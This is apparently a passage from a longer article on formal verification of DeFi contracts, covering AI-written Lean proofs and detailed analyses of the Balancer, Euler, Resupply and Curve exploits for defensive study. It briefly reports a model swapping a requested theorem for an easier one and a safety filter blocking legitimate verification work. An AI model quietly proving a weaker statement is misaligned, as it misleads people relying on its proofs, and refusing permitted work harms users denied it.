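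Even a well-designed fuzz test gives limited assurance against an attacker. A run of 100,000 random sequences has at least a 95% chance of finding a bug whose *p* is above 0.003%. That may be good enough for a program whose users only hit bugs by accident, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and can use a bug with a *p* of one in a billion to take all of a protocol's money.

### AI that writes specifications and proofs

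Proofs used to take too much work for most projects, but AI has sharply reduced that work. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou had AI agents try to verify 35 real contracts, including 19 from MakerDAO's Dai system and core contracts of Uniswap, Compound and Morpho, and the agents succeeded on all of them. Each proof shows that the bytecode refines a specification, meaning that the specification allows whatever the bytecode does on a call, unless the call runs out of gas, the prepaid budget for computation.

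First, a script translated the contract's source into a draft in Stele, a specification language that resembles Solidity but makes details such as overflow explicit. An agent completed the draft, ran it and the bytecode on the same random inputs, and corrected any differences. Then an agent wrote the proof for the proof assistant Lean to check.

The team measured the effort for nine of the larger contracts:

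| Task | Time or cost |
|---|---|
| Writing the specification | 1 to 5 hours per contract |
| Writing the proof | 6 to 35 hours per contract |
| Repairing one proof after a change to the source | Under 2 hours, compared with 18 for the original |
| Repairing it after a switch to a different compilation method | About 11 hours |
| Subscriptions for the whole evaluation | Two at $200 each |

The agents used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They completed four of the nine proofs from the initial instructions alone and needed a few messages from a person for the others. Some of the interruptions came from OpenAI's cybersecurity filter, which wrongly flagged the work as hacking and at one point cut off eight turns in a row.

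The low cost of repairs matters as much as the low cost of the first proof. Editing the code invalidates its proof, so a developer who fixed one line once had to either pay for another proof or deploy without one.

Lean guarantees that a proof follows from its definitions, but the definitions can be wrong. Two of the agents got stuck because the team's model of the EVM returned empty data when a program read 264 bytes or more from memory. That error kept them from proving true theorems, and a different error could let them prove a false one. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, recommends programming languages simple enough to define in a few pages, so that anyone interested can compare the definitions with what they know. The software that runs a verified program can also have bugs. *who watches the watchers*, a blog post from April 2026,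 reports that fuzzing a compression program that AI agents had verified in Lean exposed a memory bug in Lean's runtime.

A refinement proof would not have revealed the error in Dai either. A specification translated from the source would have let `init` run twice, as the code did, so the two would have matched. Someone still has to state the equation as a separate theorem. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou proved such a theorem for a token, showing from its Stele specification that the balances always add up to the total supply, and then used the refinement proof to carry that result over to the bytecode.

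The proofs for the 19 MakerDAO contracts run to about 628,000 lines, but nobody has to read them. People do need to read the specifications, which are more precise than the source code but also longer, at 3,233 lines compared with 2,120.

Other researchers use AI to propose properties. PropertyGPT, described in *AutoFraming*'s (2026) survey of related work, gives GPT-4 examples from Certora's reports and asks it to write similar properties for a new contract. Provers then check the properties, and the results guide revisions. *FLAMES* (2025) trains models to write invariants for contracts. *Neuroforger* (2026) instead has a model suggest a counterexample, which exact methods confirm or reject.

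A machine can catch the AI's mistakes in all of this work except writing the specification. A false counterexample fails when someone runs it, and Lean rejects an invalid proof. But a model that translates a program into logic may leave out a branch or give a number the wrong size. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) warns that such small errors can make the translation unsound, in which case the solver may prove something about a different program from the one that actually runs.

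Writing a specification can reveal bugs even before there is a proof. In Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, engineers working on the Monad blockchain report that ordinary AI review missed several bugs that became apparent once they had written precise specifications and lists of what to prove. They also found that a proof about a design can miss a bug if the program departs from it.

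*Part 1 of an explainer series on formally verifying DeFi in Lean* describes a repeat of an experiment in verifying simple financial contracts. This time the AI finished proofs by itself, while six months earlier the same setup had repeatedly needed human help.

### Buterin's case for AI-assisted proof

In 2016, Buterin told developers to keep large sums out of contracts until better tools existed. In his May 2026 essay, *A shallow dive into formal verification*, he argued that AI-assisted proof could be that tool. He was responding to people who believe that AI has made secure code impossible, or that defenders must now outspend every attacker. "I have a much more optimistic take," he wrote in the post introducing the essay, which EtherWorld reproduces in *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*.

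Buterin (2026) accepts that AI will find many bugs but expects the danger to be temporary. If attackers and defenders both only search for bugs, whichever side spends more may win. A proof removes that advantage for the property it covers, because it applies to every input an attacker could try. AI also makes it practical to write very fast low-level code and prove that it behaves like a slower, readable version.

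He doesn't claim that a proof makes software correct. To most people, correct means that a program does what its developers intended, and nobody can write down all of those intentions. In his view, tests, type systems and proofs express the same intention in several ways, so that a computer can check whether they agree. This fits what happened with Dai, where the code and the equation both described how debt should add up, and the prover found the one case in which they differed.

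Buterin also reviews failures of verified software and traces most of them to unverified parts or to properties that people forgot to specify. In one 2025 case, a cryptographic library produced different keys from the same input on different computers because its developers had not finished the proofs for one type of processor.

His argument is strongest for programs whose purpose is much simpler than their code. His examples are digital signatures, consensus algorithms and zero-knowledge proof systems. He expects software in general to divide into a small, thoroughly verified core and less reliable outer parts with few permissions. A stablecoin's accounting also has a simple purpose, since its central rule takes up one line. A complete specification of a lending market or an exchange is harder to write, and Balancer's proofs of solvency did not prevent its 2025 hack.

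Buterin advises people to let AI write both the code and the proofs, and to check for themselves what it has proved. When he tried this, one model replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one.

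## The 2025 Balancer hack and the limits of proved solvency

Balancer is an exchange protocol that runs pools on Ethereum and several other blockchains. In 2022, Certora proved that one family of its pools, the composable stable pools, could not issue shares without backing. On November 3, 2025, an attacker emptied many of these pools by exploiting a rounding error, though the property Certora had proved held throughout the theft. According to Balancer's figures, cited in AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, the attacker stole $121.1 million, of which rescuers protected or recovered $45.7 million. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* put the initial loss at about $130 million, including losses at two exchanges that had copied Balancer's code.

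### Stable pools and the number D

In a constant-product pool, any sizeable trade moves the price. That is wasteful for two tokens that should trade at a nearly fixed rate, such as ether and a token that represents ether. A stable pool keeps the price almost flat until one token runs low. *State Twins* (2026) gives the equation, which comes from the exchange Curve, for *n* tokens with balances *r*ᵢ:

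$$A n^n \sum_i r_i + D = A n^n D + \frac{D^{n+1}}{n^n \prod_i r_i}$$

*A* is a setting that controls how flat the price is, and *D* is the quantity a trade must preserve. When all the balances are equal, *D* is the number of tokens in the pool, so a pool with 100 of each of two tokens has *D* = 200. If *A* = 100, a trader who pays 10 tokens into this pool receives 9.995 of the other, compared with 9.09 from a constant-product pool. The contract finds *D* by Newton's method, which improves a guess until it stops changing.

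Depositors receive pool tokens, which are shares in the pool. The price of a share is roughly *D* divided by the number of shares, so anyone who can make the contract calculate too low a *D* can buy shares for less than they are worth.

### A 10% error on eight wei

Contracts count tokens in whole numbers of wei, with 10¹⁸ wei to one ether. Some tokens in stable pools earn interest and are worth more than one ether each, so before calculating a trade, the pool multiplies every amount by an exchange rate and drops any fraction of a wei.

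BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) describes a trade in which the attacker asked for 8 wei of one such token, cbETH. Multiplying by the rate gave 8.918, which the contract rounded down to 8, an error of about 10%. If the attacker had asked for 8 whole tokens, the contract would still have dropped less than one wei, but from 8.918 × 10¹⁸, an error smaller than one part in 10¹⁸.

The contract also rounded in the wrong direction. In these trades, the user chooses how much to receive and the pool calculates the payment, so rounding the requested amount down makes the payment too small. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the contract should have rounded up, following the common rule that rounding must favor the protocol. The developers had acknowledged in a code comment that the contract always rounded down, and described the expected impact as "minimal".

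The rounding of the requested amount explains the low payment, and BlockSec notes that Balancer's preliminary report confirmed this cause. In *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) instead blame the function that converts the pool's balances, which also rounds down.

### Shrinking the pool

The error was useless to the attacker in a pool with thousands of tokens, so they first had to empty the pool almost completely. Balancer's central contract, the Vault, lets users make a batch of trades and settle only the net result at the end. Composable pools also trade their own shares. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) of the auditing firm OpenZeppelin explain that the attacker could therefore sell shares they did not have, in effect borrowing them until the end of the batch.

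CertiK traced the attack on a pool of wrapped ether (WETH) and wstETH, a token then worth about 1.218 ether. The attacker sold 6,825.6 borrowed pool tokens for 4,270.8 wstETH and 1,977.1 WETH, leaving the pool with exactly 100 billion wei of each, or one ten-millionth of a token. They then repeated a sequence of three trades 25 times. The percentages for *D* below are estimates from the balances and prices.

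| Moment | wstETH left (wei) | WETH left (wei) | *D* relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has sold the borrowed pool tokens | 100,000,000,000 | 100,000,000,000 | 100% |
| Trade 1: buys almost all the wstETH | 5 | 221,944,531,789,055 | 100% |
| Trade 2: buys 4 more wei of wstETH | 1 | 384,371,749,713,055 | 79% |
| Trade 3: sells 6,669 wei of wstETH back | 6,670 | 4,371,749,713,055 | 79% |
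| After 25 rounds | 299 | 6,551,708,809 | 0.4% |

Trade 2 exploits the rounding error. The contract converts the pool's 5 wei of wstETH to 6.09 and the requested 4 wei to 4.87, then rounds these down to 6 and 4. It charges a price that would be right if 6 − 4 = 2 units remained. But only 1 wei remains, which the contract converts to 1.218 and rounds down to 1.

The effect on the price follows from the equation. Let *x* be the converted wstETH balance and *y* the WETH balance. When *x* is tiny and *y* is much larger than *D*, the equation for two tokens simplifies to

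$$D^3 \approx 16A\,x\,y^2$$

If *D* stays constant while *x* falls from 6 to 2, *y* must grow by a factor of √3, so the payment should be about 162.5 trillion wei. CertiK recorded 162.4 trillion. Without rounding, *x* would have fallen from 6.09 to 1.218, *y* would have grown by a factor of √5, and the attacker would have paid 274 trillion.

That discount is worth less than a dollar, but it lowers *D*. The next time the contract calculates *D*, it uses *x* = 1 instead of 2, so *D* drops by a factor of the cube root of 2, to 79% of its previous value. Twenty-five such drops would leave *D* at 0.3% of its original value.

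The attacker then bought 6,846 pool tokens for 11.0 wstETH and 13.2 WETH, about 0.4% of what they had received for selling almost the same number. After repaying the borrowed pool tokens, they kept 4,259.8 wstETH and 1,963.8 WETH from this pool alone.

According to Barda and colleagues, the first transaction took $63 million from two pools, and the attacks spread across six networks in under 30 minutes. Balancer could not pause some pools. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) reports that copycats repeated the exploit on other chains within minutes.

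### Four years of reviews

The code was safe when OpenZeppelin first audited it in early 2021. The conversion only adjusted for tokens with different numbers of decimal places, so it multiplied by powers of ten and left no fraction to drop. A comment in the code warned that this would change if anyone replaced the function that supplied the multipliers. Brener and colleagues found that Balancer's developers replaced it for three new types of pool between July and September 2021, to include exchange rates. On September 20, ten days after OpenZeppelin finished its second audit, the developers added the pool that would become the composable stable pool.

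Trail of Bits came closest to preventing the theft. According to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*, the firm found several similar rounding problems with its fuzzer Echidna in April 2021 and added a guide to rounding to its report. In October, it reported what it now identifies as the same vulnerability in Balancer's linear pools. It could not establish whether the pools were exploitable, so it gave the finding an "undetermined severity". It also recommended fuzz tests to check the rounding direction of every arithmetic operation.

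In September 2022, Trail of Bits reviewed the composable stable pools, but the agreed scope excluded the Stable Math library, which calculates *D* and the payments. Including the library might not have exposed the flaw, because the contract rounded the amount before passing it to the library. Still, anyone checking the library would have had a reason to ask how accurate its inputs were.

In August 2023, two years before the 2025 hack, BlockSec observed attacks that took more than $2.12 million from Balancer's users. The attackers exploited rounding down in the linear pools, which distorted a price that other pools relied on.

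### What Certora had proved

Certora worked on the composable pools from June to September 2022. Its report, *Stable Pool* (2022), names three contract files and a particular version of the code, and concludes that the code is correct "with respect to the formal rules" that Balancer and Certora had written. Two researchers also reviewed the code by hand. After the hack, Certora described the main results as two properties:

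1. The sum of all users' pool tokens never exceeds the recorded total supply.
2. Nobody can mint pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

The first is close to the token invariant described earlier, and the attack did not violate it. Composable pools hold a large stock of their own shares. The attacker's trades moved shares into and out of that stock, so whenever one balance grew, another shrank.

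The second property also held. The 75 trades between wstETH and WETH minted no pool tokens. When the attacker bought 6,846 pool tokens at the end, the pool's assets increased by 11.0 wstETH and 13.2 WETH. That was far too little for so many tokens, but the proved rule evidently did not require a fair price. Certora wrote that the two properties ensured that user balances "always reflected actual underlying assets". That claim is too strong, since after the theft the other depositors had as many pool tokens as before but almost no assets backing them.

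The proof also relied on a simplified version of the library, in which Certora replaced the Stable Math functions with abstractions. Certora now concedes that this can hide small rounding errors that compound. There were therefore two gaps, and a better rule would not necessarily have closed both. Provers handle the original functions badly because the equation for *D* multiplies several unknowns and Newton's method runs in a loop.

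### Testing the missing properties

Certora identified two properties that would have exposed the bug. One is that swapping one token for another and back must never yield more than the original amount. The other is that no user operation may lower the value of a pool token.

Both properties fail on trade 2. Suppose the attacker pays 162.4 trillion wei of WETH for 4 wei of wstETH and immediately sells the 4 wei back. For the sale, the contract calculates that *x* rises from 1 to 5, so *y* must shrink by a factor of √5. Ignoring fees, the attacker receives about 212 trillion wei of WETH, a gain of 31%. Even if the fee took one of the 4 wei, the gain would be 18%. The second property fails more directly, because *D* falls by 21% while the number of pool tokens stays the same.

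Neither test requires finding the whole attack. A prover that could handle the arithmetic would only have to find one bad trade, and it would report even a gain of a few wei. People might still dismiss such a small gain. Trail of Bits points out that a 1 wei error may seem insignificant when a fuzzer first finds it, even if it can be profitable in a pool with little money and the right settings. The firm also considers the rule "rounding must favor the protocol" too weak, because it can miss problems that arise over a series of operations.

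Another approach is to prove a limit on the accumulated error. *Formal State-Machine Models for Uniswap v3 Concentrated-Liquidity AMMs* (2025) does this for constant-product pools. If the product of the balances is *K*, and the pool calculates one new balance by dividing *K* by the other and rounding down, a single trade lowers the product by less than the balance it divided by. Over *n* trades in which that balance never exceeds *B*,

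$$|K_n - K_0| \le nB$$

With thousands of tokens on each side, 75 trades change the product by less than one part in 10¹⁸. But with 5 wei on one side and 222 trillion on the other, *K* is only five times *B*, so after five trades the limit is as large as the product. The theorem still holds, but it gives no useful guarantee unless the developers also make the contract enforce a minimum balance.

The round-trip rule doesn't suit every pool either. Cantina's *Balancer* report describes a profitable round trip in ReCLAMM, a newer Balancer design that adjusts its price range over time. Someone could push the price out of range, wait for the pool to adjust, and trade back at the depositors' expense. The report rates the problem as low risk because it was unlikely to occur. The profit doesn't depend on rounding, and a rule for such a pool has to account for the time between the two trades.

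### What the proofs of version 3 cover

The hacked pools belonged to version 2 of Balancer. Certora and Trail of Bits confirmed that version 3 did not have this bug. Version 3 moved all conversions into the Vault, calculated everything to 18 decimal places, replaced composable pools with a simpler mechanism, and specified a rounding direction for every calculation.

Certora reviewed version 3 in August and September 2024, while the code was still changing. Its report, *Balancer V3* (2024), again reports that the contracts are correct with respect to Certora's formal rules. Certora says the Vault was still too complex for a full proof, so it proved the round-trip rule, `swappingBackAndForth`, only for a simplified pool. The team added tests where the prover could not finish.

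The simplified proof covers every trade size and every set of balances, including a pool with 5 wei left. It can therefore catch a mistake in the general logic of a swap, but not one in the part Certora simplified, such as a wrong rounding direction inside a real pool's formula. Certora concludes that such exploits are "highly unlikely", which is a judgment about the design and the tests as well as the proof. Trail of Bits recommends concentrating fuzz tests on whatever a proof leaves out, which seems the best available check on the real arithmetic.

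Other parts of version 3 had worse problems. In December 2024, Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) listed 21 issues, three of which could have let someone drain the Vault. In one, the code missed an update to the Vault's records when it collected fees. The code had kept changing, so some of these bugs may not have been in the versions Certora checked.

### Was the specification or the method at fault?

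Certora concludes that proofs of solvency are not sufficient. On this view, the prover worked correctly, but the specification was too weak. Nobody has found an error in the 2022 proofs, and the remedy is to add the two missing rules and reuse them for other exchanges. A list of proved properties also lets outsiders look for gaps, which is hard to do with an audit report that lists only the bugs found.

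The less forgiving view is that choosing the specification is part of formal verification, so if experts get the specification wrong for years, the method has failed. The round-trip rule takes one sentence to state and requires no knowledge of Balancer's code. Trail of Bits had warned about rounding before Certora started. Four firms reviewed parts of version 2, yet the bug remained in live code for about four years.

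A later experiment suggests that automated tools could have found the bug. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) presents Heimdallr, an AI auditor that combines a language model with the SMT solver Z3. Given Balancer's code from before the hack, the model flagged the rounding, and the solver showed that amounts of 8 or 9 wei could distort *D* if someone repeated the trade. Heimdallr did this without anyone first writing the round-trip rule. However, the researchers chose the code because they knew it had been hacked, and the model may have learned from the earlier rounding thefts. On a separate benchmark, almost half of Heimdallr's reports were false alarms when it used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

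The less forgiving view is more useful to someone deciding whether to deposit money. The attacker only had to find a valuable property that nobody had written down, without breaking anything Certora had proved. Trail of Bits advises developers to revisit their tests after every new kind of theft. If Balancer had revisited its specification in the same way after August 2023, a rule against profitable round trips would have been an obvious addition.

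## The 2023 Euler hack and how to specify a sound lending protocol

On March 13, 2023, the Ethereum lending protocol Euler lost about $197 million because one function lacked a check that the developers had put in the others. The check enforces a single rule about borrowers, and trying to prove that rule would have exposed the bug even if nobody had imagined the attack.

### Making an account insolvent at a profit

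Suppose a borrower has collateral worth *C* and a debt of *D*. The account is healthy if *D* ≤ ℓ*C*, where ℓ is the highest loan-to-value ratio the protocol allows. If the debt exceeds that limit, anyone can liquidate the account. On Euler, a liquidator took over part of the debt and received collateral worth more than that part. According to Stephens, who runs Veridise, the discount on the collateral grew as the account's health fell, up to a maximum of 20%. If *D* exceeds *C*, the account is insolvent.

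Euler also let users borrow a token against a deposit of the same token, with ℓ as high as 95%. A user could then deposit the loan and borrow again. Euler offered a shortcut that created the resulting collateral and debt in one step, and the attacker used this shortcut twice. The table shows a simplified version of the attack, in millions of Dai.

| Step | Collateral | Debt | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
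| Take a flash loan of 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Deposit 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Create 200 of collateral and 200 of debt | 220 | 200 | 10 |
| Repay 10 | 220 | 190 | 0 |
| Create another 200 of each | 420 | 390 | 0 |
| Donate 100 of collateral to Euler's reserves | 320 | 390 | 0 |

The donation leaves the account owing 70 more than it holds, so a liquidator can take its collateral at the full 20% discount. The attacker's second account does this, taking all 320 of collateral but only 256 of debt. The second account is now worth 64, while the first has a debt of 134 that nobody will repay. The attacker can withdraw 50 from the second account and stay under the 95% limit, which is enough to repay the flash loan and keep 20.

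Before a donation of *x*, the attacker's position is worth *C* − *D*. Afterwards, with a discount of δ, the liquidating account is worth δ(*C* − *x*). The attack therefore pays if

$$\delta(C - x) > C - D$$

Here 64 is greater than 30. Heavy borrowing makes this possible because it keeps *C* − *D* small compared with *C*.

BlockSec's *Euler Finance Incident* (2024) reconstructs the first theft, in which a second account withdrew 38.9 million Dai, leaving about 8.9 million after the flash loan was repaid. According to Euler Finance, a bot had copied the attacker's transaction and sent its copy first. But the copied code could pay out only to the attacker's address, so the bot's owner ended up sending the money to the attacker.

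### The audit and the money

The faulty function, `donateToReserves`, was part of a fix for an earlier bug. A researcher had reported through Euler's bug bounty program that someone could manipulate the exchange rate in an empty market and steal the first deposit. All of Euler's earlier auditors had missed this. The developers fixed the bug for new markets and added `donateToReserves` to correct the rate in some existing ones.

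Sherlock, a company that audits and insures protocols, reviewed the change before Euler deployed it in July 2022. Sherlock had reason to be careful because its insurance covered up to $10 million. Rekt News' *Euler Finance* reports that Sherlock accepted responsibility for missing the bug and agreed to pay a $4.5 million claim. Omniscia, another of Euler's auditors, said the function was outside the scope of all its audits, according to CryptoPotato.

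Stephens blames the practice of reviewing an upgrade in isolation. A reviewer who reads only the new function can see that the check is missing, but the function appears only to let people give their money away. The attacker's profit depends on the borrowing and liquidation code elsewhere in the protocol.

The thief returned nearly everything within three weeks, after negotiations and a $1 million reward offer for information leading to an arrest. By then, most of the stolen funds were in ether, which had risen in price, so Euler Finance values the returned assets at about $240 million. On April 12, users could start claiming 95,556 ether and $43 million in Dai, together worth about $223 million that day, according to CoinDesk's *Euler Finance Lets Users Redeem Recovered Funds Following $200M Theft* (2023). A 20-year-old who said he was the hacker later told a reporter that he had reviewed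 about 20 projects before attacking Euler. DL News' *How Euler overcame 'fragilities' and came back from a $200m hack* (2025) quotes him as saying he wanted to prove that he could do it.

### A rule that needs no foresight

Euler replaced the protocol with a new version and budgeted roughly $4 million for security work on it. Two Certora engineers worked with Euler's developers for six months. According to Euler Finance's *Securing Euler*, their main goal, nicknamed the Holy Grail, was to prove that a user's health changes only if the user's balances or the prices of their assets change. Certora's *The Holy Grail* announced the proof for the version 2 vault. Certora later proved a similar rule for Suilend, a lender on the Sui blockchain. Certora's *The Most Comprehensive Formal Verification On Sui* (2026) states that a healthy position stays healthy after any user operation, provided that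 prices and interest have not moved.

Let *C*′ and *D*′ be the collateral and debt after an operation. For every account and every operation, at unchanged prices and with no new interest,

$$D \le \ell C \;\Rightarrow\; D' \le \ell C'$$

Without those conditions the rule would be false, because a fall in the collateral's price or a year of interest can make an account unhealthy even if the code is perfect. Someone speaking for Euler therefore overstated the result in saying that the proof keeps accounts healthy "under all conditions". *Harnessing SMT Solvers for Formally Verifying DeFi Protocols*, a 2024 talk by Sagiv, Hoenicke and colleagues, quotes the press article containing this claim.

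The same article claims that this kind of proof would have prevented the 2023 bug, and here the claim is right. To check the donation function with ℓ = 0.95, a prover looks for numbers that satisfy

$$\underbrace{D \le 0.95\,C}_{\text{healthy before}} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{C' = C - x \;\wedge\; D' = D}_{\text{effect of the donation}} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{D' > 0.95\,C'}_{\text{unhealthy after}}$$

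One solution is *C* = 100, *D* = 90 and *x* = 10. The debt of 90 is within the limit of 95 before the donation, but the donation lowers the limit to 85.5. This counterexample involves no flash loan, second account or liquidation discount, so the person who wrote the rule did not have to think of any of them. The function would have satisfied the rule if it had ended with a health check.

The developers could still have dismissed the report, since it shows a user harming only themselves. Euler Finance gives a similar explanation for the oversight, which is that no ordinary user would want to make such a donation. A team that allows no exceptions to the rule doesn't need to work out who would profit from breaking it.

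Euler's developers had apparently written the rule down. After the hack, anajuliabit (*Euler Incident POC*, 2023) found a list of invariants in the first version's code repository. Under one entry, no action should leave an account with more risk-adjusted debt than assets, but the project's invariant tests did not cover it. anajuliabit wrote the missing test, and the donation function made it fail. Taken literally, the entry is slightly too strict. If a price crash has left an account deep in debt, a partial liquidation may improve it without making it healthy, and the entry would forbid that. The formula above avoids this problem because it applies only to accounts that were healthy before the action.

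A much simpler tool could also have found the omission. Stephens describes a detector that checks whether every function that can change a user's balance calls Euler's health check, `checkLiquidity`, before it finishes. In the contract concerned, it flags only `donateToReserves`. This takes far less work than a proof, but it only establishes that the code calls the health check, not that the check is correct.

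### Falling prices and liquidators' rewards

A lender also has to survive price changes, which no contract controls. *Formal verification of the Morpho Market core logic, in Lean 4*, a machine-checked model of the lending protocol Morpho, treats them as separate events and states how large they may be. Let *C* now be the number of collateral tokens and *p* their price. If every account is healthy and the price moves to *p*′ ≥ ℓ*p*, then

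$$D \le \ell\,C\,p \le C\,p'$$

so the collateral still covers every debt. With ℓ = 80%, the price can drop by 20% in one update. The model has a similar limit for interest. With the same ℓ, lenders stay covered if the interest added at once is at most a quarter of all outstanding loans.

The guarantee assumes that every account starts out healthy, so it no longer applies if the price falls again before liquidators have acted. It also offers little protection against manipulation. In the February 18 attack on bZx, the distorted price of the collateral was about two and a half times the market price, so returning to the market price meant a 60% fall.

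Liquidators bring accounts back to health only if it pays them to, so a specification also has to cover their reward. Suppose a liquidator repays *d* of the debt and receives collateral worth (1 + *b*)*d*, where *b* is the bonus. The loan-to-value ratio improves if

$$\frac{D-d}{C-(1+b)d} < \frac{D}{C} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{D}{C} < \frac{1}{1+b}$$

With a bonus of 10%, the boundary is a debt of about 91% of the collateral. An account with a debt of 95 against collateral of 100 is past it. If a liquidator repays 10 of the debt and takes 11 of the collateral, the account is left with a debt of 85 against collateral of 89, and its ratio rises from 95% to 95.5%. Each further liquidation raises the ratio again. The loan at UWU that an attacker pushed to 93% of its collateral was also past the boundary, since the bonus there was the same.

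The Morpho model includes a proof that partial liquidations cannot rescue an account past this boundary. Certora found the problem in Suilend's code, and the fix was to cap the bonus according to the account's current ratio. In the example, the cap would be about 5%. Certora then proved that every liquidation improves the ratio and that the liquidator always profits. But the cap reduces the reward for liquidating the accounts that most need attention. A proof about the lender's code also can't guarantee that a liquidator will find a buyer for the collateral at the price the contract uses.

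The Morpho proofs also leave out much of the real system. Their model reproduces the rounding in Morpho's arithmetic, but not its price oracle, access controls or callbacks to other contracts.

### Resupply's zero exchange rate

Resupply, another lending protocol, accepted shares in a vault as collateral. The vault was a separate contract that held crvUSD, a dollar stablecoin, and issued shares in return. In June 2025 an attacker took $9.6 million from a new Resupply market whose vault was practically empty. Veridise's *The Audit Habit That Would Have Caught Resupplyfi's $9.6m Bug* gives the arithmetic. Resupply asked the vault for *v*, the value of 10¹⁸ units of its shares, and calculated an exchange rate:

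$$\text{rate} = \left\lfloor \frac{10^{36}}{v} \right\rfloor$$

If a whole share were worth one crvUSD, *v* would be 10¹⁸ and so would the rate. The attacker donated about 2,000 crvUSD to the vault without taking any shares, then deposited 2 crvUSD and received a single unit, or 1 wei, of shares. This raised *v* to about 2 × 10³⁶. The rate then came to one half, which the contract rounded down to zero. Resupply multiplied by the rate to calculate a borrower's loan-to-value ratio, so every debt, however large, had a ratio of zero. The attacker borrowed about $10 million against the 1 wei of shares.

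At the price that the vault reported, 1 wei of shares was worth

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{36}}{10^{18}} = 2 \times 10^{18} \text{ wei} = 2 \text{ crvUSD}$$

The attacker had deposited exactly that. The donation alone would not have supported a large loan. It only made the result of the division zero.

The Holy Grail property would not have caught this if the specification had used Resupply's own definition of health, because the attacker's account was healthy by that definition. The specification has to define health independently, for instance by comparing the debt with the exact value of the collateral before any rounding. The prover must also be free to choose *v*, so that it can report any *v* above 10³⁶ as a counterexample. A user might add an assumption that excludes such prices as absurd, but the attacker produced one for about $2,000.

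The choice of assumption matters more when a protocol keeps adding markets. Auditors had repeatedly reviewed earlier forms of Resupply's lending code, but opening a market connected it to a vault whose state those reviews had not considered. A proof that holds for any value the vault returns would also cover the next market, but if the proof assumes a well-behaved vault, someone has to check that assumption each time a market opens. Euler added its donation function while trying to fix much the same weakness in empty markets.

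### Checking invariants at run time

In December 2025, Daejun Park, an engineer at the investment firm a16z crypto, proposed in a16z's *Big Ideas 2026* that DeFi move from "code is law" to "spec is law". Park wants developers to prove properties of the whole system before deployment, with AI helping to write the specifications and proofs. They would then build the same properties into the contracts as checks that every transaction must pass. A transaction that failed a check would revert, even if it exploited an unknown bug. Park writes that almost every exploit so far would have tripped such a check, though he gives no count. He expects the remaining attacks to be tiny or extremely hard to execute.

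The Euler hack supports the idea. Euler's first version checked health at run time, but each function had to call the check itself, and one didn't. A check that ran after every operation would have reverted the donation. The Resupply case is evidence against relying too heavily on such checks, because its solvency check ran and let the loan through. A check based on a manipulated price would fail in the same way.

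Specialists interviewed for DL News' *A16z Crypto wants DeFi to ditch 'code is law'* raised several drawbacks that Park's text does not discuss. Gonçalo Magalhães of Immunefi, which runs bug bounty programs, said that extra checks raise transaction fees and could drive users away. The added fee depends on the invariant. Checking one borrower's health takes a few calculations, while adding up thousands of accounts on every transaction would be impractical. A contract can keep a running total instead, but that total may be wrong, as it could be in Dai's accounting.

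Magalhães also said that invariants can't cover exploits that developers could not reasonably anticipate. This is only partly true of Euler, where a general rule would have stopped an attack that nobody had anticipated. The claim fits Resupply better, because someone first had to realize that the exchange rate could be zero.

Felix Wilhelm, co-founder of the security firm Asymmetric Research, had a more serious objection. For many real hacks, he said, it is difficult or impossible to write an invariant that detects the theft and never triggers in normal use. A limit on withdrawals, for example, would also stop a large depositor from leaving. A badly chosen rule can even freeze the whole market. If a contract rejects any transaction that ends with some debt uncovered, then after a price crash it would reject even partial repayments. Developers can avoid this by forbidding only transactions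 that make the shortfall worse.

Wilhelm added that teams typically use such checks to detect unusual activity, which often limits the damage rather than preventing it. The lending protocol Maple, for example, re-checks most of its listed properties on every block, according to its *Invariants*. Monitoring can't undo a completed theft, but it might have saved most of the money at Euler. The bot's copied attack took about $8.8 million at 8:50:59, and the original attacker did not start until 8:56:35. An automatic alarm that could pause the protocol would have had more than five minutes to protect the other $188 million.

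## The 2023 Curve hack and compiler bugs beneath correct source code

On July 30, 2023, attackers took about $60 million from four pools of the exchange Curve through reentrant calls, although the pools' source code contained locks against such calls. Unlike the Euler hack, which exploited a check the developers had forgotten, this one was possible because the compiler for the pools' language, Vyper, translated the locks wrongly. A correct proof about the source code would not have revealed this error.

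### One lock compiled into several

Vyper is a Python-like language for Ethereum contracts. To protect a function, a programmer writes `@nonreentrant("lock")` above it, and the compiler reserves a storage slot, a numbered place in the contract's records. When someone calls the function, the bytecode stops with an error if the slot is already set. Otherwise it sets the slot and clears it when the function ends. Functions with the same lock name should share one slot, so that nobody can enter one while another is running.

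In versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0 of the compiler, each function got a slot of its own. For a pool with three locked functions, the two layouts look like this:

| Storage slot | Correct compiler (0.3.1) | Faulty compiler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lock shared by all three functions | Lock of `add_liquidity` |
| 1 | First ordinary variable | Lock of `exchange` |
| 2 | Second ordinary variable | Lock of `remove_liquidity` |
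| 3 | Third ordinary variable | First ordinary variable |

While `remove_liquidity` pays out a depositor under the faulty layout, slot 2 is set but slot 0 is not, so the depositor's contract can't call `remove_liquidity` again but can call `add_liquidity`. Chen's *Vyper hack timeline* (2023) describes how researchers discovered this on the day of the attack by decompiling a pool and seeing that `add_liquidity` checked slot 0 while `remove_liquidity` checked slot 2.

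A simplified pool with one asset shows how an attacker profits from this. Suppose the pool holds 100 ether against 100 shares, and the attacker owns 90 of them. The attacker withdraws, and the pool sends 90 ether before it cancels the shares. The pool now holds 10 ether but still records 100 shares, so a share appears to be worth 0.1 ether. The attacker's contract deposits the 90 ether again and receives 900 new shares. The withdrawal then finishes and cancels the original 90. The attacker now owns 900 of the 910 shares, worth 98.9 of the pool's 100 ether, and has taken 8.9 of the 10 ether that belonged to everyone else.

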